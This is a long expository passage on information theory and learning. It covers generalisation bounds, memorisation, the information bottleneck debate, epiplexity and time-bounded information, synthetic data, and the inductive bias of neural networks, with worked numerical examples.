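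A learner could do better in this example by ignoring the data and setting every weight to zero, but only because the coins are known to be fair. Three results show that the difficulty is more general. Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues proved in 2023 that mutual-information, CMI and PAC-Bayes bounds can't establish the best known guarantees for gradient descent on convex problems. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights in the analysis, as in the methods that blur each step, doesn't fix this, because enough noise to hide the sample also increases the loss too much.

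Roi Livni showed in the same year that the problem isn't specific to gradient descent. For some convex problems, any learner that gets close to the lowest possible loss must have an I(W;S) that grows with the number of weights, even though the number of examples it needs does not. In 2024 Idan Attias and colleagues proved a corresponding result for CMI. In a standard class of convex problems, a learner whose loss is within ε of the best must reveal on the order of 1/ε² bits about which examples it used. About 1/ε² examples are enough to learn that well, so a learner that uses only that many must reveal a constant fraction of its sample. Attias and colleagues also constructed an attack that identifies a large share of the training examples in such problems.

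These results show that a large number of accidental bits doesn't prove that a model has overfit, even when gradient descent works as well as theory allows. They are worst-case results for problems the researchers designed, so image classifiers and language models may not behave this way.

### When refusing to memorise makes a model worse

A model can have a small gap and still have a high test error. For example, a model that ignores its data has no gap but predicts no better than chance. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that when data contain many rare types of example, an accurate learner has to memorise labels it has seen only once.

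Take a task with many equally common groups of examples, where all members of a group share a yes-or-no label and the labels of different groups are unrelated. As in the first section, the sample has as many examples as there are groups. About 37% of the groups then don't appear in the sample, another 37% appear exactly once, and the rest appear more often. Compare a learner that fits every label with a cautious one that only trusts labels it has seen at least twice and otherwise guesses:

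| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every label | 0% | 18% | 18 points |
| Guesses for groups seen once | 18% | 37% | 18 points |

The cautious learner keeps less information from its sample, but its gap is no smaller and its test error is twice as high. A learner can't distinguish in advance between a one-off label that is a mistake and one that is the only evidence about a rare group. Feldman's argument depends on such groups together making up a substantial share of the data. If most one-off labels were wrong, the cautious learner would do better.

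A label shared by a whole group is information about the distribution, so it isn't accidental information in the sense of the first section. But a learner may also have to store irrelevant details of the examples, as in Brown and colleagues' tasks. At the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, Feldman, Guy Kornowski and Xin Lyu showed how quickly the amount it must store falls as the sample grows, for several simple classification tasks. With only a few examples, an accurate learner must store accidental information in proportion to the length of an example.

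Suppose, for instance, that a group has a template of yes-or-no features, and each example is a copy of the template with 40% of the features flipped at random. After one example, the learner can only store that copy, which contains 0.97 accidental bits per feature. After 101 examples, it can store the majority value of each feature, which is wrong for about 2% of features and leaves about 0.15 accidental bits per feature. After 1,001 examples, practically none remain.

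## Whether training compresses what the layers keep about inputs

The bounds in the previous section depend on what the weights record about the training sample. A network's activations, the numbers each layer calculates from an input and passes to the next layer, hold a different kind of information. They carry information about the current input, which may not be in the training sample, and the next input replaces them. A network can hold much more of one kind of information than the other. For example, a network with random, untrained weights holds no information about any training sample, yet its first layer may preserve every pixel of a photograph.

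According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, training removes information about the input from the layers' activations if it isn't needed to predict the label, and this is why networks generalise. Researchers have disputed both claims since 2018.

### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a rule for choosing the best summary T of an input X when the aim is to predict a label Y. The best summary minimises

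I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

where β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for each bit about the label.

Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and Y is whether it is odd or even. A copy of the number contains 3 bits about X and 1 bit about Y, so with β = 2 it scores 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. A summary that records only whether the number is odd scores 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, the lowest possible score. A summary that is the same for every number scores 0, and is the best choice when β is below 1.

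When the input predicts the label imperfectly, the best summary can change more gradually with β. Varying β then traces a curve of the most label information a summary can contain for each amount of input information. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a well-trained network should lie near this curve. The layers form a chain, so by the data processing inequality a later layer can't contain more information about the input or the label than an earlier one.

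### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked both quantities during training. Their networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Each input was one of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 yes-or-no values, and a nearly deterministic rule assigned it one of two labels. They usually trained 50 networks, each with different starting weights and a different random choice of training patterns.

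To estimate the information in a layer, they divided the range of each unit's output into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin the output fell into. Two patterns of output across the layer counted as the same if every unit's output fell into the same bin in both.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands of further passes. They called the second phase compression, and found that the layers ended up close to the bottleneck curve.

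Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the change of phase to the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Early in training, the gradients of different batches were mostly similar, but from about the 350th pass, the differences between them were larger than the average gradient. The weights then wandered almost at random among settings with low training error. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this wandering erases details of the input that don't affect the label, and they believed that this compression largely explains why deep learning doesn't overfit.

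Their own result from training on only 5% of the patterns fits this poorly. The layers lost label information during the compression phase, and the researchers attributed the resulting overfitting largely to compression.

### Saturating units and bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tested three claims: that a compression phase follows the fitting phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the noise in stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none of the three holds in general.

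Much of the dispute concerns the combination of tanh and fixed bins. Take one tanh unit that multiplies its input by a weight w, and four equally likely inputs:

| Input | Output at w = 0.5 | Output at w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.905 | −1.00000 |
| −1 | −0.462 | −0.99991 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.99991 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 1.00000 |

With 30 bins, the outputs at w = 0.5 fall into four different bins and appear to contain 2 bits about the input. At w = 5 the unit still keeps all the information, because the outputs for 1 and 3 differ by 0.00009, but the outputs fall into only two bins and appear to contain 1 bit. If the label is the sign of the input, the unit then looks like a perfect bottleneck. The binned estimate can therefore fall as weights grow during training, even when no information is lost.

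A ReLU unit with a positive weight w outputs 0 for negative inputs, w for an input of 1, and 3w for an input of 3, so a larger weight moves its positive outputs further apart. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with ReLU units.

Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the 2017 findings with full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise. When only part of the input mattered for the task, the layers compressed the irrelevant part while fitting the labels, not afterwards. The total information about the input could keep rising during this compression.

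A more basic problem is that the exact value of I(X;T) doesn't change during training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that an ordinary network adds no noise to its activations. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;T) is infinite in a tanh network. If they are 4,096 equally likely patterns, tanh layers give each pattern a different output with practically any weights, so I(X;T) is 12 bits in every layer throughout training. When they repeated the 2017 calculation with smaller bins, the estimates approached 12 bits.

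Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had themselves warned that mutual information can't distinguish simple deterministic functions from complex ones, and recommended adding noise. But they added the noise to the rule that produces the labels, which leaves I(X;T) at 12 bits.

### What the bins measured

Goldfeld and colleagues then studied networks in which each hidden unit adds Gaussian noise to its output, both during training and afterwards, so I(X;T) is finite and can change. A little noise hardly reduced accuracy. On handwritten digits, a network averaged 50 errors without noise, 51 with a noise level of 0.1 and 86 with a level of 0.2.

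In the four-input example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have much the same effect as the bins. At w = 0.5 the outputs remain easy to tell apart, and the unit transmits 2 bits. At w = 5 the noise is about 100 times larger than the difference between the outputs for 1 and 3, so the unit transmits only 1 bit. The information is roughly the logarithm of the number of output clusters that can still be told apart despite the noise.

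Some of the noisy networks compressed, and in all of them I(X;T) followed how tightly the activations clustered. Inputs from the same class also formed clusters in ordinary networks, and the binned estimate tracked this clustering. The 2017 experiments had therefore detected a real geometric change, in which activations moved close together relative to the width of a bin. Goldfeld and colleagues also gave evidence that compression may not cause generalisation.

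The number of samples needed to estimate mutual information accurately grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using a formula from statistical physics that gives the mutual information directly for certain large networks. To keep the formula valid, they wrote most weight matrices as the product of a fixed random rotation, a diagonal matrix and another fixed rotation, and trained only the diagonal matrix. The calculation assumes a tiny amount of noise, although they trained the networks without any.

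In their linear networks, information about the input rose throughout training, and the networks still generalised well. They also trained two non-linear networks, one with ReLU units and one with a straight-line approximation of tanh, to recover one yes-or-no label from 500 correlated numbers. Both classified more than 99% of test examples correctly. In both, information about the input fell in every hidden layer, after at most a short rise at the beginning.

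The ReLU result supports Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that compression doesn't require units that saturate at both ends. But the deeper layers didn't compress more strongly, and Gabrié and colleagues found no clear link between compression and generalisation. In the tanh-like network, two layers went through an initial phase without compression, yet test accuracy didn't lag behind training accuracy. The formula also has no proof for trained non-linear networks.

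In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues answered the objection about bins by adjusting them to the range of the activations. They found compression with several kinds of unit, including ones that don't saturate. The amount of compression varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalisation. Shwartz-Ziv nevertheless repeated the original claims in his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), that training has two phases and that the layers end up very close to the bound.

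### Language models near the bound

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report the same two phases in language models with billions of weights. Their estimator works as follows:

1. Rescale the activations at each position in a text to length 1, so that only their direction remains.
2. Compare this direction with 100 random reference directions and turn the similarities into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer directions.
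3. Average the shares over all positions and calculate the entropy of the average.
4. Do the same for each group of positions with the same current token, and subtract the average entropy of the groups.

The result is an estimate of the information about the current token. Conklin and colleagues average it over the layers and divide it by its largest possible value, log2(100), or 6.64 bits. To estimate the label information, they group the positions by the next token instead. They also group them by sequences of two, three or four tokens. They measure how close a model is to the bottleneck bound by the ratio of label information to input information, which they take to be 1 at the bound.

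They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo 2, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the 7-billion-weight version, both quantities rose early in training. As the loss levelled off, the information about the current token fell while the label information held steady. The 32-billion-weight version also moved towards the bound, but the 1-billion-weight version oscillated and slowly drifted away from it. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of weights to compress data of a given complexity.

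Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated with the average score on six benchmarks (0.52). Label information alone did not correlate significantly with the scores. The ratio predicted results in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions, where the correlation was 0.07.

The old objections apply only partly to this estimator. It ignores the length of the activations, so growing weights can't pile them up in the outermost bins as they did with tanh. Halving the number of reference directions changed the values but not the two-phase pattern. But language models are deterministic too, and different texts almost always produce different activations, so the exact information about the current token is probably constant. The estimate can change only because the method blurs the activations. The estimate equals the information in a single reference direction, picked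 at random according to the shares in step 2. By the argument of Goldfeld and colleagues, it therefore measures how activations cluster by angle, at a resolution the analyst sets.

That resolution is coarse. The highest score for the current token among the open models was 0.15, or 1 bit, while a token has an entropy of about 11 bits by Ord's figures. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites evidence that even late layers contain very rich information, and notes that training doesn't guarantee convergence to an optimal bottleneck.

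The position of the bound is also uncertain. Conklin and colleagues couldn't calculate the bottleneck curve for the largest vocabularies, so they used the line where input and label information are equal, which they acknowledge is generally looser than the true curve. Suppose the input is one fair coin toss and the label agrees with it nine times in ten. A layer that keeps the whole toss has 0.53 bits about the label, and no summary can contain more than 0.64 bits about the label for each bit about the input. A model that reached this best possible ratio would still appear to be well short of the line, where the ratio is 1. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same text than for judging whether any of them is optimal.

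The ratio was also higher for longer sequences, which Conklin and colleagues see as a sign that models compress contextual information better. Sparse data would produce part of this increase even without better compression. If the four-token sequence ending at a position and the one following it each occur only once in the text, both groupings contain only that position. When this is true throughout the text, the two estimates are identical and the ratio is exactly 1, whatever the model has learned. Sparse data doesn't explain why the ratio changed during training, since the text stayed the same.

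The correlation with benchmark scores doesn't establish that compression makes models better. The 47 models also differ in size, training data and later fine-tuning, any of which could affect both the ratio and the scores.

### From the weights to the activations

Achille and colleagues note that the last layer of an image classifier can retain enough information to reconstruct the original image. They therefore count only the information that the network effectively uses, and connect it to the information in the weights.

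The earlier count of bits in the weights depends on how much noise the weights can tolerate before the predictions get worse. Noise in the weights also blurs the activations. The effective information in a layer is what its activations would still reveal about the input if the weights contained that much noise.

Suppose one unit outputs the width of an object plus an adjustable weight, and another outputs the brightness of the photograph plus an adjustable weight. Both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The next layer relies on the width and ignores the brightness. Anyone who reads the activations exactly can recover both features. But if the predictions tolerate noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first weight and 10 in the second, the layer has 3.3 bits of effective information about the width and 0.007 bits about the brightness.

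Achille and colleagues show that when the Fisher information of the weights falls, the effective information about the input falls too, because the weights can then tolerate more noise. They combine this with an earlier theorem by Achille and Soatto that, among layers that keep all the information about the label, the one with the least information about the input is also the least sensitive to irrelevant variation, such as lighting. A network that predicts well with little information in its weights should therefore be largely unaffected by irrelevant features of new inputs. The network must predict well for this to follow, since a network that gives every input the same answer also needs very little information in its weights.

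The derivation is approximate and requires low noise. Converting Fisher information to bits also assumes that the noisy activations nearly determine the input. This assumption is least accurate for a layer that ignores much of its input, which is the case the result is meant to explain.

The link also works in only one direction. A network that has memorised random labels for pictures in ten classes may output only a class name, which contains at most 3.3 bits about the picture, while its weights hold thousands of bits about the training sample.

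## Structure that computation adds to data

Under the measures so far, everything a model learns comes from its training data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess without any human games. It started with the rules and random weights, played against itself, and adjusted the weights to fit the results. The rules and the training procedure fit in a short program. Yet AlphaZero learned to play better than any human, and its weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions.

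### A large result from a short program

Suppose AlphaZero's program gets all its random numbers from a 64-bit seed. Running it again with the same seed produces the same games and final weights. Only the seed can vary, so the entropy of the weights is at most 64 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object and then halts, leads to a similar conclusion. The 50-kilobyte program and its seed output the weights, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most about 50 kilobytes, however many megabytes they fill.

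By the data processing inequality, the games can't contain more information about anything than the program and seed that produced them. Synthetic data consists of training examples that a program generates from its own rules or existing data, and the same reasoning seems to make all of it worthless.

These results are correct, but they ignore how long a computation takes. An observer with unlimited time could follow every line of play to the end of the game, and would learn nothing from AlphaZero's weights. A player with only a few minutes per move has to rely on knowledge worked out in advance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Marc Finzi and colleagues, January 2026, revised in March) therefore includes computing time in its definition of information.

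### Two-part codes with a time limit

Their definition starts from the two-part code, which describes a model and then encodes the data with the model's probabilities. They allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. Within that limit, a program must be able to calculate the probability of any possible data set and to generate random samples. Among these programs, let P* be the one that minimises

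|P| + average of log2(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and X is the whole data set. The two parts of this shortest code have separate names:

- The **epiplexity** S_T(X) is |P*|, the length of the program. The name is short for "epistemic complexity".
- The **time-bounded entropy** H_T(X) is the average of log2(1/P*(X)), the number of bits needed to encode the data with that program.

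A million fair coin flips have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every sequence the same probability. The string 01 repeated endlessly has very little of either, while a large collection of English text has a lot of both.

Pseudorandom numbers show the effect of the time limit. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is only 128 bits, because the seed determines it. But its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. A fast program that encoded the string in noticeably fewer bits would distinguish it from coin flips, which the generator's definition rules out. The epiplexity is close to zero because the short program that treats the bits as coin flips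 already encodes the string about as well as any fast program can, so a longer program would add bits without saving any. With unlimited time, a program could try all 2^128 seeds and reduce the total to about 128 bits plus the length of the generator.

Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for programs whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of the data. The proof assumes that secure generators exist. Nobody has proved this assumption, but modern cryptography depends on it.

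The requirement to calculate probabilities is essential here because the generator is a short, fast program that can produce the string. But calculating the probability of a given string requires working out whether any seed leads to it, and no fast method can do that.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the word "epiplexity" mainly in a second sense, for the mutual information between an agent's state and the hidden structure of its environment. The data processing inequality does limit this quantity.

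### Sophistication and usable information

Earlier researchers had tried to separate structure from chance. In 1988, Moshe Koppel introduced sophistication, which is roughly the length of the structural part of an object's shortest description, with no limit on computing time. Nobody can prove that any particular string has sophistication above a certain constant, typically a few thousand bits. Simply adding a time limit makes the measure useless, because a general-purpose interpreter with a timer could then serve as the structural part of every string's description, with everything specific to the string in the other part.

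In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of usable information that depends on the observer. They defined a version of entropy as the lowest average surprisal that any model in a chosen family can reach. The usable information in an input is how much this entropy falls when the models are given the input.

For example, let the input be two fair random bits, and let the label be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The input determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But logistic regression, the kind of model used for the spam filter above, can't do better than predicting a 50% probability for each label, so the usable information for that family is zero. If someone adds a third input that records whether the two bits differ, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, so the data processing inequality holds, but the calculation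 made the information available to a simple model.

Finzi and colleagues point out that this approach limits the time needed to use a model but not the time needed to find it. It also measures only how well the best model predicts, so it is closer to time-bounded entropy than to epiplexity. For example, two yes-or-no tasks can each have 1 bit of usable information per label, even if one needs a single line of code and the other a network with a billion weights.

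### Three rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value of 0 or 1 to each combination, so it takes 8 bits to specify.

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the row that follows 48 steps after a random row of 64 cells, using 100 million tokens for each of three rules. The starting row determines the final one, so under all three rules the Shannon entropy of the answer given the starting row is zero.

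| Rule | Each cell's new value | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Quickly reaches its best value | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Doesn't fall | At its maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | Flips if either neighbour is 1 | Falls slowly throughout | Medium | High |

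Over 48 steps, rule 15 shifts the row 48 places to the right, and the 48 inversions cancel out. A model can learn this almost immediately. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing. Rule 54 produces small patterns called gliders, which travel along the row and collide in regular ways, so a model that recognises them can predict part of the outcome without following every step.

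All three data sets come from 8-bit rules and take the same amount of computation to generate. The length of the generating program therefore doesn't determine how much structure a learner with limited time can find in its output.

### Working backwards to what the generator knew

A detective novelist can choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards. A reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues, which the writer never had to do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used this example to explain why predicting text can require understanding it.

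Finzi and colleagues built two simple versions of this situation. In one, rule 30 runs for four steps on a row of 32 cells, and the model has to predict the result with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. The hidden cells are random, so the best possible loss is h bits. The models reached it, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. With three cells hidden, there are eight possible starting rows, and the models' behaviour was consistent with calculating the result of each one and eliminating those that conflicted with the part of the result already visible. This takes a longer program than applying the rule to a known row, and the measured epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden.

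The other version uses sequences of 512 symbols drawn from an alphabet of eight. A random table gives the probability that each symbol follows each other one. The model sees the table with the entries for h symbols missing, and then predicts the sequence. It only needs to look up the probabilities if the table is complete, and only needs to estimate them from the symbols so far if the table is empty. The program that generates the sequences never does this estimation. If the table is partly filled, the model needs both skills, and the measured epiplexity was higher than at either extreme.

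### The order of the data

In Shannon's theory, two pieces of data carry the same total information in either order, but the order can matter a great deal to a learner with limited time. For example, a learner that has already seen two large primes can quickly multiply them, so their product takes almost no extra bits to describe. If the learner sees the product first, it has no known fast way to find the primes, even though the product determines them.

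Finzi and colleagues prove that if functions exist that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, the order of the data can change its total time-bounded entropy. The difference grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n, where n is the length of the input. The guaranteed gap is still modest, since log2 n is only about 20 for a million-bit input. They also tested transformers on eight steps of rule 30. The transformers predicted the final row from the starting row perfectly, but their loss stayed above the Shannon entropy when they predicted the starting row from the final one.

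A more natural example uses records of chess games from Lichess. One data set listed each game's moves and then its final position, and the other listed the final position first. Working out the position from the moves only takes bookkeeping, but working out the moves from the position requires guessing how the game went. With enough training computation, the position-first order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little training computation, the two orders gave the same results, perhaps because the models had learned only surface patterns common to both.

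Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two new tasks. The models did about equally well on puzzles that ask for the best move, but those trained with the position first were significantly more accurate at judging which side is ahead and by how much. This is consistent with the idea that the harder order made them learn more about chess positions. But the second task presents the board in the notation that began every game in those models' training data, so familiarity with it may explain part of the advantage.

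### When more computing shortens the program

With enough time, the learner no longer needs all this structure. In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer. One predicts the final row directly, while the other writes out the intermediate rows and so can apply the 8-bit rule repeatedly.

At low computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total code. Its epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because the models learned to recognise more kinds of glider and collision. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, likely because these models had learned the rule itself.

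Chess has a similar threshold, but it requires far more computation than any real computer can perform. A very short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. AlphaZero needs a much longer description to play well with far less computation per move.

The blogger kothasuhas gives an example from mathematics in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*. A short program could list every theorem provable in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, by trying every possible string and keeping those that Lean accepts, but it would be too slow to be practical. A learner with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stores the parts of mathematics that recur most often.

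Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare in natural data. A short program might also, in principle, simulate the physics that produced a photograph, but no real observer could run it.

### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding, which gives an explicit code for the trained model, to compare web text, chess games and small synthetic images that resemble photographs. They set a compute limit of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and trained models of up to 160 million weights on at most 5 billion tokens. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99% of their information was random detail, such as the exact value of each pixel. In all three, epiplexity was only a tiny share of the total information.

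The size of the measured data sets is unclear, because the main text gives 5 billion tokens and the figure caption gives 1 billion. The paper's formula for computing time gives 6.4 × 10^18 operations for training the largest model on 5 billion tokens and then encoding a 5-billion-token data set, or 5.1 × 10^18 if the encoded data set has 1 billion tokens. The stated budget lies between these two figures, so it doesn't show which size is correct. The number of bits depends on the size, but the reported ranking is the same either way.

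They also estimated epiplexity for data sets of a trillion tokens from published scaling laws, formulas that predict how the loss falls as models and data grow. Language again had the most epiplexity. Replacing the raw pixels of images with learned codes for small patches significantly increased their epiplexity.

If epiplexity measures reusable structure, these rankings could help explain why models trained on text can be adapted to many other tasks. But text, chess and images differ in many other ways, including how closely they resemble the tasks people want models to do.

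A comparison within text gives somewhat better evidence. Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that Yiding Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, trains more on the parts of a data set where the loss is falling fastest. In their tests, models with 1.3 billion weights trained this way on 125 billion tokens of text did better on a set of new tasks than models trained on an ordinary sample. Finzi and colleagues found that the method also increased the estimated epiplexity. That increase is unsurprising, because choosing data with a rapidly falling loss comes close to maximising the estimate directly. The better performance on new tasks is more informative, but it comes from a single comparison between two ways of sampling.

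### How reliable the numbers are

The easiest estimate of epiplexity, which comes from prequential coding, is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is heuristic. It subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference isn't itself an upper limit. The method also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit.

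Requential coding avoids both problems by producing an actual program. But that program gives an upper limit only on the total, S_T + H_T, because the best program might have a longer or shorter model part. For example, one program might have a model part of 1,000 bits and encode the data in 9,000, while another has a model part of 5,000 bits and encodes the data in 5,001. The epiplexity is 1,000 bits, because the first total is one bit shorter. Shortening the second model part by two bits would raise the epiplexity to 4,998 bits but lower the smallest total by only one bit.

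Epiplexity values also depend on the learner, and Finzi and colleagues searched only among transformers trained in particular ways. The change in the image results shows how much the format of the data can matter. A reported value is also incomplete without its computing budget. With typical scaling laws for language, epiplexity at small budgets grows as the 0.19th power of the computation, so a budget ten times larger raises it by about 55%.

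Slow learning also increases the estimate. If the loss falls as the 0.28th power of the number of training tokens, the area above the final loss is 0.39 × the number of tokens × the loss that more data could still remove. For a trillion tokens and a removable loss of 0.1 bits per token, this is 39 billion bits, or 4.9 gigabytes. If the model learned more slowly and the removable loss were 0.2 bits, the estimate would double. Finzi and colleagues interpret slower improvement as a sign that the data has more structure to absorb, but it could also mean that the learner is inefficient, like the coin predictor in an earlier section that ignored its first hundred flips. Careful tuning reduces this inefficiency but can't rule it out.

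The theory gives little support for such large values. The strongest general result in the paper is that, if one-way functions exist, there are data sources whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n. This is tiny compared with gigabytes, and the proof doesn't identify any such source. The high epiplexity of text is therefore an empirical finding about the best models trained so far. A much shorter program that predicts text just as fast and as well might exist.

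### Structure that doesn't help

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task. A version of chess with different knight moves might contain as much structure as real chess, but learning it would be poor preparation for playing the real game.

Li (2026) tested this point in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, using small transformers and artificial sequences of 64 tokens. Most of each sequence followed nested, repetitive background patterns unrelated to the later task. The last six tokens could contain the relevant rule, which depended on whether two tokens belonged to the same group. The background patterns were richer in data set A than in data set B, but only 10% of the sequences in A contained the rule, compared with 95% in B. After training, Li froze each model and tested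 how well a small added network could use its activations to apply the rule when the background patterns changed.

Li's score for learned structure was higher for data set A than for data set B in all three runs. But models trained on B were more accurate in two runs, by 25 and 47 percentage points, and less accurate by 0.6 points in the third. When Li made the rule equally common in both data sets but kept the difference in background patterns, the average difference in accuracy nearly vanished.

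The experiment supports the distinction between structure in general and structure relevant to a task, but it doesn't test epiplexity itself. Li's score is essentially the best loss on held-out data, and a lower loss counts as more structure. In the chess experiment, the order with more epiplexity had the higher loss. Li also notes that the results come from three runs on artificial data with one type of model.

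No independent group seems to have published a replication of the main epiplexity experiments by October 2026. Later work has mostly applied the measure. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), for example, uses it to choose and create training data. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither way of estimating epiplexity provides a low-compute signal for each batch that gradient descent could use to increase epiplexity directly.

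### What synthetic data can add

The data processing inequality still limits what synthetic data can reveal about the world. A language model that has no information about a town's population can write a million articles about the town without revealing it. But synthetic data can contain the results of long calculations that another model can use without repeating the work. AlphaZero's games did this. The rules of the game already determined which positions were winning, but finding out took an enormous amount of play. Each game's result carried only about one bit of information, and the weights accumulated what millions of games had in common.

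Finzi and colleagues recommend generating such data with transformations that have no simple, fast inverse. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, as with rule 15, a learner can undo it too and encode the original data instead. The transformation can then add little more to the total code length than the length of that program. Being hard to reverse isn't enough, since rule 30 is thought to be hard to reverse and the models learned nothing from its output. Useful synthetic data must also contain patterns that the learner can find within its budget, as with rule 54.

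Self-play could in principle keep producing such patterns, because each improvement changes the games that follow. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) extends the prequential estimate to track how much a model can still learn from data it generates itself. Its experiments are small, and its authors call them "diagnostic rather than exhaustive".

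What a model has to learn from data also depends on what it already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a program that simulates market crises to train a risk model. A model that sees only the simulated prices has to discover their structure. If it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply, but only if the model has time to run the code. Similarly, a model that knows the 8 bits of rule 54 but can't carry out 48 steps still has to learn about gliders. The prices also reflect the simulator's assumptions about markets, and a risk model can learn those equally well whether they are right or wrong.

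## What the bit count leaves open about behaviour

A learner with unlimited computing time could extract everything in a training sample and still have no basis for choosing between answers to an input outside the sample. Two models can fit the same examples and store the same number of bits about them, yet behave differently on other inputs.

### Sixty-four labels out of 128

Seven yes-or-no inputs can form 2^7 = 128 patterns. A function that answers 0 or 1 for each pattern is one of 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38. Suppose a learner sees the correct answers for 64 of the patterns. Each answer rules out half of the remaining functions, so 2^64 of them still fit, or about 18 billion billion. For any pattern the learner hasn't seen, exactly half of these functions answer 0 and half answer 1. If all functions are equally likely at the start, singling out one takes 128 bits, of which the labels supply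 64 and the learner has to supply the rest.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses this system to study which functions neural networks learn, and compares them with a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the 64 labels. The random learner did no better than chance on the other 64 patterns.

With seven inputs, more labels would soon cover every possible case, but with images they can't. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a trillion labelled images would still leave practically all of them unlabelled.

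Choosing a small class of models doesn't determine behaviour on new inputs either. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that an unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict its output for 0. The rule "the output equals the input" gives 0. But the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, fits the same three examples and gives 9. Each rule belongs to a class of only 361 functions, so a bound based on class size is the same for both.

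Past experience can't be the original source of the preference, because guessing what kind of function comes next is itself a learning problem, and the same count applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function. Each day, only the creatures that answer correctly survive. If every function is equally common at birth, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

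### A bias that exists before training

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. In a network, some of this bias comes from the architecture and the random starting weights. One can observe this by setting the weights at random and recording which function the untrained network computes. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, a hundred million attempts would practically never produce the same one twice.

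Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), using a network with two hidden layers of 40 units. Some functions turned up far more often than others, and all the common ones were simple, meaning that a compression method could greatly shorten each one's list of 128 answers. A follow-up, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), proved that large enough networks can express every Boolean function, so the bias doesn't come from an inability to express complex ones. The entropy in its title measures how evenly a function's answers are split between 0 and 1. In very wide networks, the bias towards uneven splits grows with the number of ReLU layers.

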